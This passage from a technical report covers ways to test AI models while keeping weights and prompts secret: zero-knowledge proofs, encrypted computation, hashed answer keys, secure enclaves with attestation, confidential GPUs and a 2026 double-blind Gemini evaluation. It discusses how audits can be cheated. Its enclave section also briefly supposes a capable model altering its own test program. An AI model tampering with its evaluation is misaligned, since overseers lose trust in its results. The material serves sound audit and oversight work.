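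3. The developer runs the model on a test question x, gets an answer y and records the data needed for the proof.
4. The developer computes a proof π from the proving key, the weights, the question and the answer: Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π. Anyone with the verification key can check that weights with the hash H(W) turn x into y, without seeing the weights.
5. After repeating this for every question, the developer either publishes all the proofs, so that readers can calculate the score, or makes a final proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the stated score.

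Publishing all the proofs takes less computation and lets readers look for other patterns, such as worse results for one group of people. But it also exposes the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. The final proof can keep the answers private, but someone has to check the code that calculates the score. That is easy when each question has one correct answer. If an AI model grades the answers, as in MLCommons's benchmark, the grading needs a proof too, or the evaluator has to receive the answers and grade them itself.

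Step 4 is the difficult part. Xia and colleagues explain that the developer first commits to the intermediate values of the run as well as the weights. For functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. Most of a language model's computation, however, is multiplying large grids of numbers. Each entry in the result is a long sum, which a verifier can check without adding up its terms by using a method called sumcheck.

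Suppose the developer claims that the formula g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy gives a total of 11 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The four terms are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. To prove it, the developer adds up the terms over y only and sends the resulting formula:

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2 + 7X

The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11. It then picks a random number, say 5, for which the formula gives 37. The developer has to justify 37, so it sends g(5, Y) = 11 + 15Y. The values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, which gives 71. Finally, it uses the earlier commitment to check that g(5, 4) is 71.

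If the developer had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false formula, such as 2 + 8X. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so a false formula almost always gives a wrong value at a random point. Here 2 + 8X gives 42 instead of 37, and the developer has to defend another false claim in the next round.

A sum over 2^n terms takes n rounds. If the formulas have degree at most d, a false claim passes with probability at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can pick from for each random challenge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses about 2^124 values. For a billion terms and degree 3, this limit is about 90 in 2^124. Real systems derive the challenges from a hash of the developer's earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to be online.

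The formulas reveal something about the secret numbers. A zero-knowledge system masks the formulas with random values, while a simpler system, such as Sable, sends them unmasked.

The developer has to know every question to make the proof, so this method protects only the weights. The evaluator can partly fix this by revealing the questions only after the developer has committed to its weights. The developer then can't train that model on the questions, though it could train its next model on them.

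### What proving costs

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system for catching providers that secretly substitute a smaller model to save money. The system takes 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (individual weights). Times for the same model vary widely with the software and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the "Large" version, with only 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

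*DiFR* (2025) calls such proofs prohibitively slow for language models. It cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another, zkLLM, that takes 803 seconds per run for one with 13 billion. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate seems far too high, because it counts the commitment again for every token, although Solberg says it needs to be done only once. The developer also doesn't need to prove each token separately. Once a reply exists, the developer can run the whole text through the model in a single pass and prove that pass, as Solberg does.

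*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving a test score. According to Xia and colleagues, it proves that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs that an auditor chose. For a 512-token input, proving time rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as the models grew about a hundredfold, to 13 billion parameters. These times cover only the main operations.

The largest model here is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Solberg, who built a competing system, reports that Anthropic's FlashProve proves runs of this model.

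| System | Model size (parameters) | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s on one graphics processor | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | One run | 21.8 s on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 130.6 s on one graphics processor, main operations only | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor | No |
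| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s on one graphics processor | Yes |

The hardware and the proven statements differ too much for a strict ranking, but Sable's figures are detailed enough to estimate what a test would cost. Suppose the test has 1,000 prompts, and each prompt and its reply total 4,096 tokens. At 92.5 seconds per prompt, the proofs take 25.7 hours on one graphics processor. At the rental price Solberg uses, $2.50 an hour, that costs about $64. Proving the prompts in groups of four lowers the cost to about $44. Running the same prompts without proofs would take about half an hour and cost a little over a dollar.

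With separate proofs, the verifier would receive about 132 gibibytes of data and need just over five hours on one processor core to check it. These figures leave out the one-time work of committing to the weights and preparing the software.

A developer with a secret model shouldn't use Sable as it stands. Each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them. Nineteen tests of 1,000 prompts each would reach that number if every prompt were proved separately.

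FlashProve hides the weights. At the speed Solberg reports, 1,000 prompts of up to 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer but not for an essay or a computer program. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard.

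Long replies also raise the cost. With Sable, 1,000 texts of 16,384 tokens each would take about 110 hours and cost roughly $276. A single text of 32,000 tokens did not fit in the memory of Solberg's graphics processor, which rules out many tasks in which a model reasons at length or uses tools. Xia and colleagues explain that a proof must account for every intermediate value, and that these values take up far more memory than the model itself.

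Some proofs need less computation but give up secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. When the verifier doesn't have the model, the proof must also include the weights on that path.

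### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced the answers, but the developer may have committed to the wrong weights, such as those of a weaker model than the one it sells or an early version of a dangerous one. South and colleagues propose that users later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash. This helps with models that the public uses, but not with one that the developer keeps for itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers give at least one independent body a commitment to every saved version of a model, without revealing the weights. An evaluator could then choose which version to test, though a developer could still leave out a secret model.

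A proof also remains valid if the developer trained the model on the questions beforehand or if the prompts elicited its abilities poorly.

The parties need to agree on several details of the run in advance. A developer could hide an instruction before each question telling the model to do badly, so the verifier has to see the whole text that the model received. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the developer could also repeat the test until it liked the result. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the verifier supplies. The developer could still refuse to deliver an unwelcome proof, so the parties should also agree on how to count missing proofs.

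The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the original. Sable's proof covers a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give different results on different machines. For one model, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two others, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by 1.4 to 1.7 points. A drop of that size could change the outcome if a legal limit lies within two points of the score.

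### Computing on hidden prompts

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation can hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the evaluator.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The evaluator encrypts a prompt with a key that only it holds. The developer runs its model on the encrypted prompt and sends back an encrypted answer, which only the evaluator can read. For example, if an encrypted input is 5 and the model multiplies it by a weight of 3, the developer gets an encrypted 15 without learning the 5 or the 15.

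Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into shares that look random. Two parties working with remainders after division by 101 could split the number 7 into 90 and 18, because 90 + 18 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. Neither share reveals anything by itself. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder:

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

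If one party holds a₁ and b₁ and the other holds a₂ and b₂, neither can calculate the terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ in the product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) alone. They have to exchange disguised messages to do it, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each token.

With homomorphic encryption, the developer's computer does most of the work, and the evaluator can wait for the answer. Multi-party computation requires both sides to stay connected throughout. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that both methods add significant overhead, and that much of the overhead in multi-party computation comes from communication. With homomorphic encryption, the holder of the decryption key sees every answer, while a multi-party computation can include the grading and reveal only the final score.

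Xia and colleagues note that research on both methods has mainly addressed confidentiality, not verification. In a basic homomorphic scheme, the developer could run a cheaper model on the encrypted prompts and the evaluator might not notice. Some forms of multi-party computation detect when a party departs from the procedure, but a developer can still enter the wrong weights at the start. The parties would also need a commitment and a proof, which would add to the cost.

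Hiding the prompts also stops the developer from checking whether the evaluator is using them to extract details of the model. The developer instead has to limit how many questions the evaluator asks and how much information comes back. For now, both methods are most plausible for short tests with fixed questions.

### Publishing hashed answers

Hashmarks, a protocol from 2023, lets a developer score its own model on public questions without receiving the answer key. It is for subjects such as biological weapons, where a list of questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous.

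Experts write questions and hash their answers. They then try to answer one another's questions, hash those answers and send the hashes to an auditor. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or whose hashes differ, without needing to read the answers. It publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. A developer puts each question to its model, hashes the reply and checks whether it matches the published hash.

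Because any difference in wording changes the hash, each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The method can't score a plan, a computer program or an explanation.

Its main weakness is that anyone can guess answers and hash them until one matches. To slow the guessing, the protocol uses a hash function that takes a lot of time and memory. With the suggested settings, one processor core computes about one hash a minute. An attacker could still solve a yes-or-no question in two minutes. Trying a list of 50,000 chemical names would take about 35 days on one core, but less than an hour on 1,000. Experts therefore have to choose questions whose answers are obscure as well as exact.

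The protocol also mixes each question into the hash of its answer, a technique called salting, so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashed answers and use it on every question. But salting doesn't protect a question with few plausible answers, because an attacker can hash each one with the question until a hash matches. A language model can speed this up by ranking the most likely answers first.

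The protocol's designer replies that Hashmarks only has to make the answers harder to find this way than through other routes, and that a model with the right answer among its first hundred guesses already had part of the knowledge. This is only partly convincing, because someone with a hundred candidate methods and no way to test them would gain a great deal from learning which one is right. The designer accepts that this confirmation has some value to an attacker.

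The public questions may also draw attention to dangerous subjects. The designer suggests adding harmless questions as decoys, but they make the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern dangerous knowledge, a model could score 90% while missing every one of them. Reporting only the total score wouldn't stop an attacker either, because they could change one answer at a time and see how the total changes.

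The developer can also lie about its score, so Hashmarks by itself is useful only to a developer that wants to know its model's true score. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm the score, but it would also have to cover the deliberately slow hash, which would probably take a lot of computation.

### Which arrangement to choose

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who could cheat | Main cost | Claims it can test |
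|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface with a contract | The developer can see the prompts; the evaluator sees the answers | The developer, by keeping prompts or switching models | Queries and legal work | A demonstrated ability; failure rates and resistance to attack, if the evaluator trusts the developer |
| Developer's premises | The developer can see the whole test; the evaluator may see the model's internals | The developer, by watching or preparing the model; the evaluator, by remembering secrets | Skilled staff on both sides | Most claims, including what a skilled attacker could elicit |
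| Neutral third party | The third party sees everything; the others see the agreed result | The third party, or anyone who breaks into its systems | Secure computers and expert staff | Most claims, if the third party has the expertise |
| Secure enclave | Each side sees the agreed result | Anyone who can exploit the chip or its software | Specialised hardware and setup | Mainly failure rates on fixed benchmarks |
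| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer sees the test; the evaluator sees the answers or only the score | The developer, by committing to the wrong model or training on the questions | About $64 for 1,000 prompts with Sable, which doesn't hide the weights | Scores on fixed tests with short replies |
| Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation | The developer sees no prompts; the evaluator sees the answers or only the score | The developer, by using the wrong model; the evaluator, by extracting details | Heavy computation or communication | Short fixed tests |
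| Hashmarks | Everyone sees the questions; the experts know the answers | The developer, by misreporting its score; outsiders, by guessing answers | Expert time and slow hashing | Knowledge with one exact answer |

The parties should first rule out any arrangement that can't give the access needed to test their claim. From the rest, they should choose the cheapest one in which nobody who would gain from cheating could cheat undetected.

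The developer's interface is often enough for an auditor with plenty of spare questions and a contract that a court will enforce. An enclave is the better choice for a fixed benchmark if the questions are hard to replace and both sides trust the same chip. Tests that need long elicitation should run on the developer's premises if the evaluator can risk revealing its questions, and with a neutral third party if it can't. A zero-knowledge proof makes sense when the questions are already public or about to be retired and the dispute is over whether the developer reported its score honestly. Encrypted computation suits parties that can't agree on a chip or an intermediary to trust, but the test has to be small.

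## How a secure enclave keeps both sides' material hidden

Before a developer sends its weights to an enclave, it needs to know that the enclave will not leak them, and an evaluator needs the same assurance about its prompts. Neither can inspect the machine, which is often in a cloud company's data centre, so both rely on a series of checks that starts with a secret inside the chip and ends with each side sending its material to the enclave.

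### From the chip's secret to the release of data

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip that supports enclaves. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses for its certificates.

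When an enclave starts, the chip generates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who runs the computer or physically inspects its memory finds only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption keeps the computer's owner out, but the software inside the enclave still has to read the weights and the prompts to run the test. The parties therefore need to know exactly what that software is. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. The result is called the enclave's measurement. A common way to calculate it is to fold each new hash into the previous value:

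mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layer i))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on the ones before it, so changing a single line of the operating system changes the final measurement, even if the test program stays the same. The layers and the chip together make up the trusted computing base, everything that must work correctly for the secrets to stay safe.

The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the measurement. The enclave also creates a pair of keys at start-up and puts the public one in the report, so that only this enclave can decrypt what people send it. Without that step, a dishonest operator could show a genuine report from one machine and collect the data on another.

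An operator could also show an old report, saved before someone altered the software. To prevent this, the recipient chooses a random number, called a nonce, and the chip must include it in the report it signs. A saved report can't contain a number that the recipient has just chosen.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) reduces the recipient's job to three checks. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the expected one, and the nonce must be correct. If all three checks pass, the developer encrypts its weights with the enclave's public key and sends them. The evaluator runs the same checks before sending its prompts, so neither party has to rely on the other's checks.

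These checks take little time. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a processor and a graphics processor (GPU) together. They were using pre-production hardware and had to skip verifying Intel's signature and ignore some GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. They also ran everything on one machine to avoid network delays. A full check between two organisations would take somewhat longer, but the delay would hardly matter in a test that runs for hours.

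### Why outsiders should be able to rebuild the software

A measurement is only a hash of the software. Someone who sees the same hash every day learns that the software hasn't changed, but not whether it copies the prompts to the developer. To find that out, they need the source code and a way to confirm that the hash came from that code.

Publishing the source code isn't enough, because two people can build the same code and get different hashes. The tools that turn source code into a running program often insert details such as the date or a file's location. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who builds the program from the published source gets exactly the same file and can work out the expected measurement.

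An evaluator who lacks the skills to rebuild the software can rely on someone else's rebuild. Trask and colleagues note that all honest rebuilders get the same value, so even one person can expose substituted software by publishing a mismatch.

Someone also has to read the code, because a program can match its measurement and still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. An administrator could wait until the parties had checked the attestation, then log in and change the program. Schambach and colleagues describe a similar problem in Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, whose administrators can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine. Their design gives the decryption keys to the test program instead of the whole machine and disables the operating system's tools for copying out memory.

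The expected measurement should be public before the test begins. Bicakci, who writes about public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications, proposes a signed list of approved hashes in a log that nobody can edit without detection. If an applicant complains, the agency then can't change its account of which model it had approved. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain the list, because an agency that maintains it has a conflict of interest.

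The 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind's Gemini model only partly met this standard. The source code of the enclave's operating system was open, Google published the expected measurements, and outsiders had validated the build process. But outsiders could not reproduce the builds, because each build requires a private signing key. The evaluators could confirm that they were getting the build whose measurements Google had published, but they had to trust that it was made from the published source code.

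Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of the software, such as the processor's own internal code. Trask and colleagues regard this as acceptable because users already depend on the manufacturer for the signature. This code is also the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use a special version against one evaluator. A recipient can also refuse any version that is too old.

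### A complete design: Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built these checks into a full procedure for testing a model. They assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor will share its code and data only with a regulator, and that the computer belongs to someone whom neither side trusts. They also want members of the public to be able to confirm that the model answering them is the one that the auditor tested. The design has six security goals:

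- **Model verifiability:** the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** each result belongs to an approved version of the audit.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the audit data stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the public can see the enclave's software and the hashes of the model and audit, and can repeat the build.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one session remains for the next.
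- **Output verifiability:** a user can check that a reply came from the audited model.

The design is meant to withstand attackers who intercept or alter network traffic, and attackers who have physical access to the computer or administrator rights on it. It doesn't cover attackers who stop the system from working.

It has three protocols, Prepare, Audit and Inference, and each uses the same method to get a secret file into an enclave. The enclave generates a public key pk and a secret key sk, and publishes an attestation that contains pk. The sender checks the attestation, then uses pk to create a one-time key k and a wrapped copy of it, c:

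Encapsulate(pk) → (k, c)

The sender encrypts the file with k and sends it to the enclave together with c. The enclave recovers the one-time key with its secret key and decrypts the file:

Decapsulate(sk, c) → k

Anyone who intercepts the message lacks sk and can't recover k. If someone alters the encrypted file on the way, decryption fails.

Prepare is for models too large for the enclave used in the audit. The developer sends its full model, M, to an enclave, which quantises it, storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave hashes both M and the smaller version, M_q, and publishes an attestation containing the two hashes. It then encrypts M_q so that only the developer can read it, and shuts down.

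In the Audit protocol, the developer sends its model, M_q, to a new enclave, and the auditor sends its test code and questions. Each side encrypts its files with a different one-time key, so neither can decrypt the other's. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that prevents the auditor's code or the model from interfering with the rest of the software. It then publishes only a single overall result, R, and an attestation that ties R to the hashes of the model and the audit.

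The developer can't read the auditor's code in this design, so it relies on the sandbox and on the rule that only one result leaves. Schnabl and colleagues describe the attestation as covering R, but in their pseudocode the enclave attests only the hashes of the model and the audit and publishes R separately. An implementation should include R in the signed data, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

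Inference is the model's use after the audit. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer sends the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the attestations. A user then sends the enclave an encrypted prompt and receives an encrypted reply. The reply comes with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is harmful, the user can show this attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

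| Protocol | What the enclave receives | What it releases | What the attestation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The full model, from the developer | The quantised model, encrypted to the developer | Hashes of both versions of the model |
| Audit | The quantised model, from the developer; the test code and questions, from the auditor | The overall result, to everyone | Hashes of the model and the audit, and (in the description) the result |
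| Inference | The model, from the developer; a prompt, from the user | The reply, encrypted to the user | The model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result |

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit a quantised version of a model, then serve the full model to the public. Users could use hashes to trace the full model to the quantised version and its score. This proves that the audited version came from the model in use, but not that the two behave alike. A regulator enforcing a limit on a dangerous ability should be wary of this approach, since quantising can lower a model's performance, and the full model might exceed the limit even if the quantised version does not.

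Even with encryption, the Inference protocol also leaves the developer with the risk that users will learn about the model by sending it carefully chosen prompts, as they can through an ordinary interface.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service, which had no GPU access at the time. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and quantised it to 4 bits per weight to make it fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries of news articles, and responses to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a GPU with the model at 16 bits per weight.

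| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version, mostly because it ran a language model on an ordinary processor. Moving from the GPU to four CPU cores without the enclave multiplied the cost by 21.7, and adding the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 as the prototype's cost relative to a GPU, but that figure excludes the cost of the enclave.

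The factor of 2.2 comes mostly from Amazon's hardware requirements rather than from encryption. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores without one. Its cost doubled because Amazon's system required a machine with eight cores, and the enclave could use only four of them.

If an evaluator ran the 12,000 prompts of MLCommons's official safety benchmark at these speeds, and each answer were 200 tokens long, the prototype would take about 15 days and cost $139. The GPU would take a little over three hours and cost about $3. The evaluator could shorten the wait by running several enclaves at once, but the total cost would stay the same.

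The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the model's answers. The three processor versions scored between 48.6% and 52.6%, and Schnabl and colleagues say the differences come from randomness in how the model chooses its words. They attribute the GPU's higher score to the model's greater precision there and a difference in how much text it could take in. In the toxicity test, the model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts in the enclave and 2.6% on the GPU.

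The grading software also couldn't read some of the model's answers. Excluding them raises accuracy in the enclave from 51.4% to 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues could discover this because they had access to the answers. In a sealed test that released only the overall result, an evaluator would see 51.4% and might wrongly conclude that the model lacked knowledge when it had only failed to follow the answer format. The audit code should therefore report unreadable answers separately.

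### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA has extended enclaves to its GPUs, beginning with the H100. The GPU works with an enclave on the main processor and produces its own signed report. Before using the GPU, software in the enclave sends it a nonce, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates, and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The processor and GPU then agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

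Schnabl and colleagues expected a version of their system on such hardware to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Researchers who have since tested confidential GPUs have mostly found much smaller penalties, though their figures differ considerably. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who had some support from Intel, tested an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work at a Mozilla company, used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Schambach and colleagues tested the newer H200. Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight of the still newer B200s (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). They work at Confidential.ai and so have a commercial interest in low figures.

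| Measured by | GPUs | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15% and 17% at a fixed request rate |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35–63%, as reported |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
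| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% or 3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how people calculate the loss. Wang and colleagues divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, which gives 17.7% and 21.1%. The percentages in the table use the normal speed as the divisor, which is more usual. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for confidential work on a single H100.

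Much of the remaining slowdown comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command to a B200 GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One widely used program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. This delay is fixed, so it matters less when the GPU does more work in each step, for example by answering many prompts together. In a simplified test program, bundling the commands cut the extra time per step from 141% to 4%.

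The standard software in the table also runs slower in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait while each new token is copied back to the main processor. Normally, the GPU keeps working during the copy. Asad and Grunseid modified the software to remove most of this waiting. An evaluator who uses an unmodified version can expect losses closer to a third.

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so they have to run on several. Chrapek and colleagues explain that the H100 doesn't protect NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs, so confidential data has to take a slower route through the main processor. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limitation of their approach. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, encrypts NVLink traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this encryption slowed the connection by between 10% and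 18%, but it slowed the model as a whole much less because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data.

The loss was greatest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers. Multiple-choice benchmarks have short answers, so their loss is near the top of this range. Evaluators can still easily tolerate a loss of that size on a test of a few thousand prompts.

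Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Larger models would need several machines. Confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with a network card, so traffic between machines has to go through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model down. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed.

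### What an attested score proves

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. In Attestable Audits, it also shows which test the software ran on which model and, if the signed data includes the score, what the score was. If the auditor later retires its questions and publishes them with the test code, anyone can hash the files and confirm that they match the attestation.

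A secure enclave does not make the test fair or the score correct. Bicakci stresses that a poor model will produce poor assessments even when the attestation is valid, and that a flawed scoring guide will remain flawed however consistently the enclave applies it. An attestation also does not show whether the evaluator elicited the model's abilities well or whether the developer had trained the model on leaked questions.

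It also depends on the hardware, since someone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge a report for a test that never ran.

The start-up measurement is a hash of the software at that moment, and nothing recalculates it while the test is running. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a capable model tried to alter its own test program, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. For that to happen, the enclave would need additional software that keeps checking the program and that the model could not tamper with.

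Attestation also can't show that a published score is the only one the enclave produced. The computer's operator can block what the enclave sends, even without being able to read it, so an operator who favours the developer could repeat the audit and let only the best result through. The parties can make this harder by requiring the enclave to register in a public log before either side sends its files, and by treating every registered audit without a result as a failure until someone explains why the result is missing.

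## Running a double-blind evaluation step by step

OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute tested the procedure using GPT-2 and five rows of biology data instead of real secrets. A leak would have done no harm, so the group could concentrate on whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it.

Each organisation set up a small cluster of computers and installed PySyft on it. Trask and colleagues call this kind of installation a Datasite, a server that stores an organisation's sensitive files and controls what outsiders may do with them. A third copy of PySyft ran inside an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. To connect the three servers, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each connection.

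A researcher at either organisation could then propose a test. The researcher couldn't see the other side's files, so each Datasite also offered a mock version with the same structure as the real file but invented contents. A mock of the biology dataset could have the same question and answer columns, filled with made-up sentences. The researcher used the mocks to write a test program, then submitted it with policies on its inputs, outputs and how it could run. Staff on both sides read the program, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the test. The Datasites sent the stand-ins for the secret files to the enclave only after both sides had approved. The enclave then ran the program, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

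Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the result accounted for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Trask and colleagues attribute this short delay to immature software. They want future research on how to avoid the half-hour of discussion.

The 28 minutes probably understate the human effort, because they seem to leave out installing the software and getting permission inside each organisation. Trask and colleagues list the time these permissions take as one of their measures of the method, but they publish no figure for it. Security staff would also take longer to approve a program that handles real weights. A test with thousands of prompts would need much more computing time than one with five rows, so the computer's share would rise above 4%.

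Discussion time matters most when evaluators need several attempts to bring out a model's abilities. If they revise the test program five times and each version takes as long to approve as in the rehearsal, the people involved spend about two and a quarter hours on approvals.

OpenMined had reason to expect this. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* is a case study by a designer who led PyGrid, an earlier OpenMined platform, and interviewed AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. The designer found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended, because people couldn't interpret its technical guarantees or tell how it would enforce their policies. The designer's proposals included a page where each party could read a computation's purpose, discuss it and vote on it, and a simplified view of its progress for people who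 don't read code. Participants in the 2024 rehearsal similarly asked for an equivalent of the padlock that browsers show for an encrypted connection. That would save time, but browsers also show the padlock for dishonest websites, and a simple enclave symbol could mislead people in the same way.

### The 2026 evaluations

In 2026 two organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that Google was not supposed to see. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *The Launch of AVERI*, by co-founder Miles Brundage, describes it as a US nonprofit that wants to make outside auditing of leading AI companies effective and universal. The other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts to try to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore.

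AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve set of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. MLCommons therefore still had to trust AVERI with its prompts, and the enclave was there so that it didn't have to trust Google with them too.

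AVERI did the work in July and August 2026 and took no payment, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, which draws on AVERI's own account. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind.

Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the "world's first" double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, and OpenMined makes the same claim. Both organisations took part in the evaluation, and OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early supporters. Trask and colleagues, thirty authors from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, are more cautious in the joint technical report. They believe this was the first time two organisations used the technology to keep one's frontier-class weights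 and the other's closed benchmark secret from each other. They also mention a close precedent, in which MLCommons's MedPerf platform tested encrypted medical-imaging models inside a Google enclave.

"Frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, which Google presented as the fastest and cheapest member of the Gemini 2.5 family. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database, dates the preview version to 17 June 2025, so the model was more than a year old by the time of the test. Still, Google had never released the weights, so they were secret, unlike GPT-2's.

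### Protecting two users from each other

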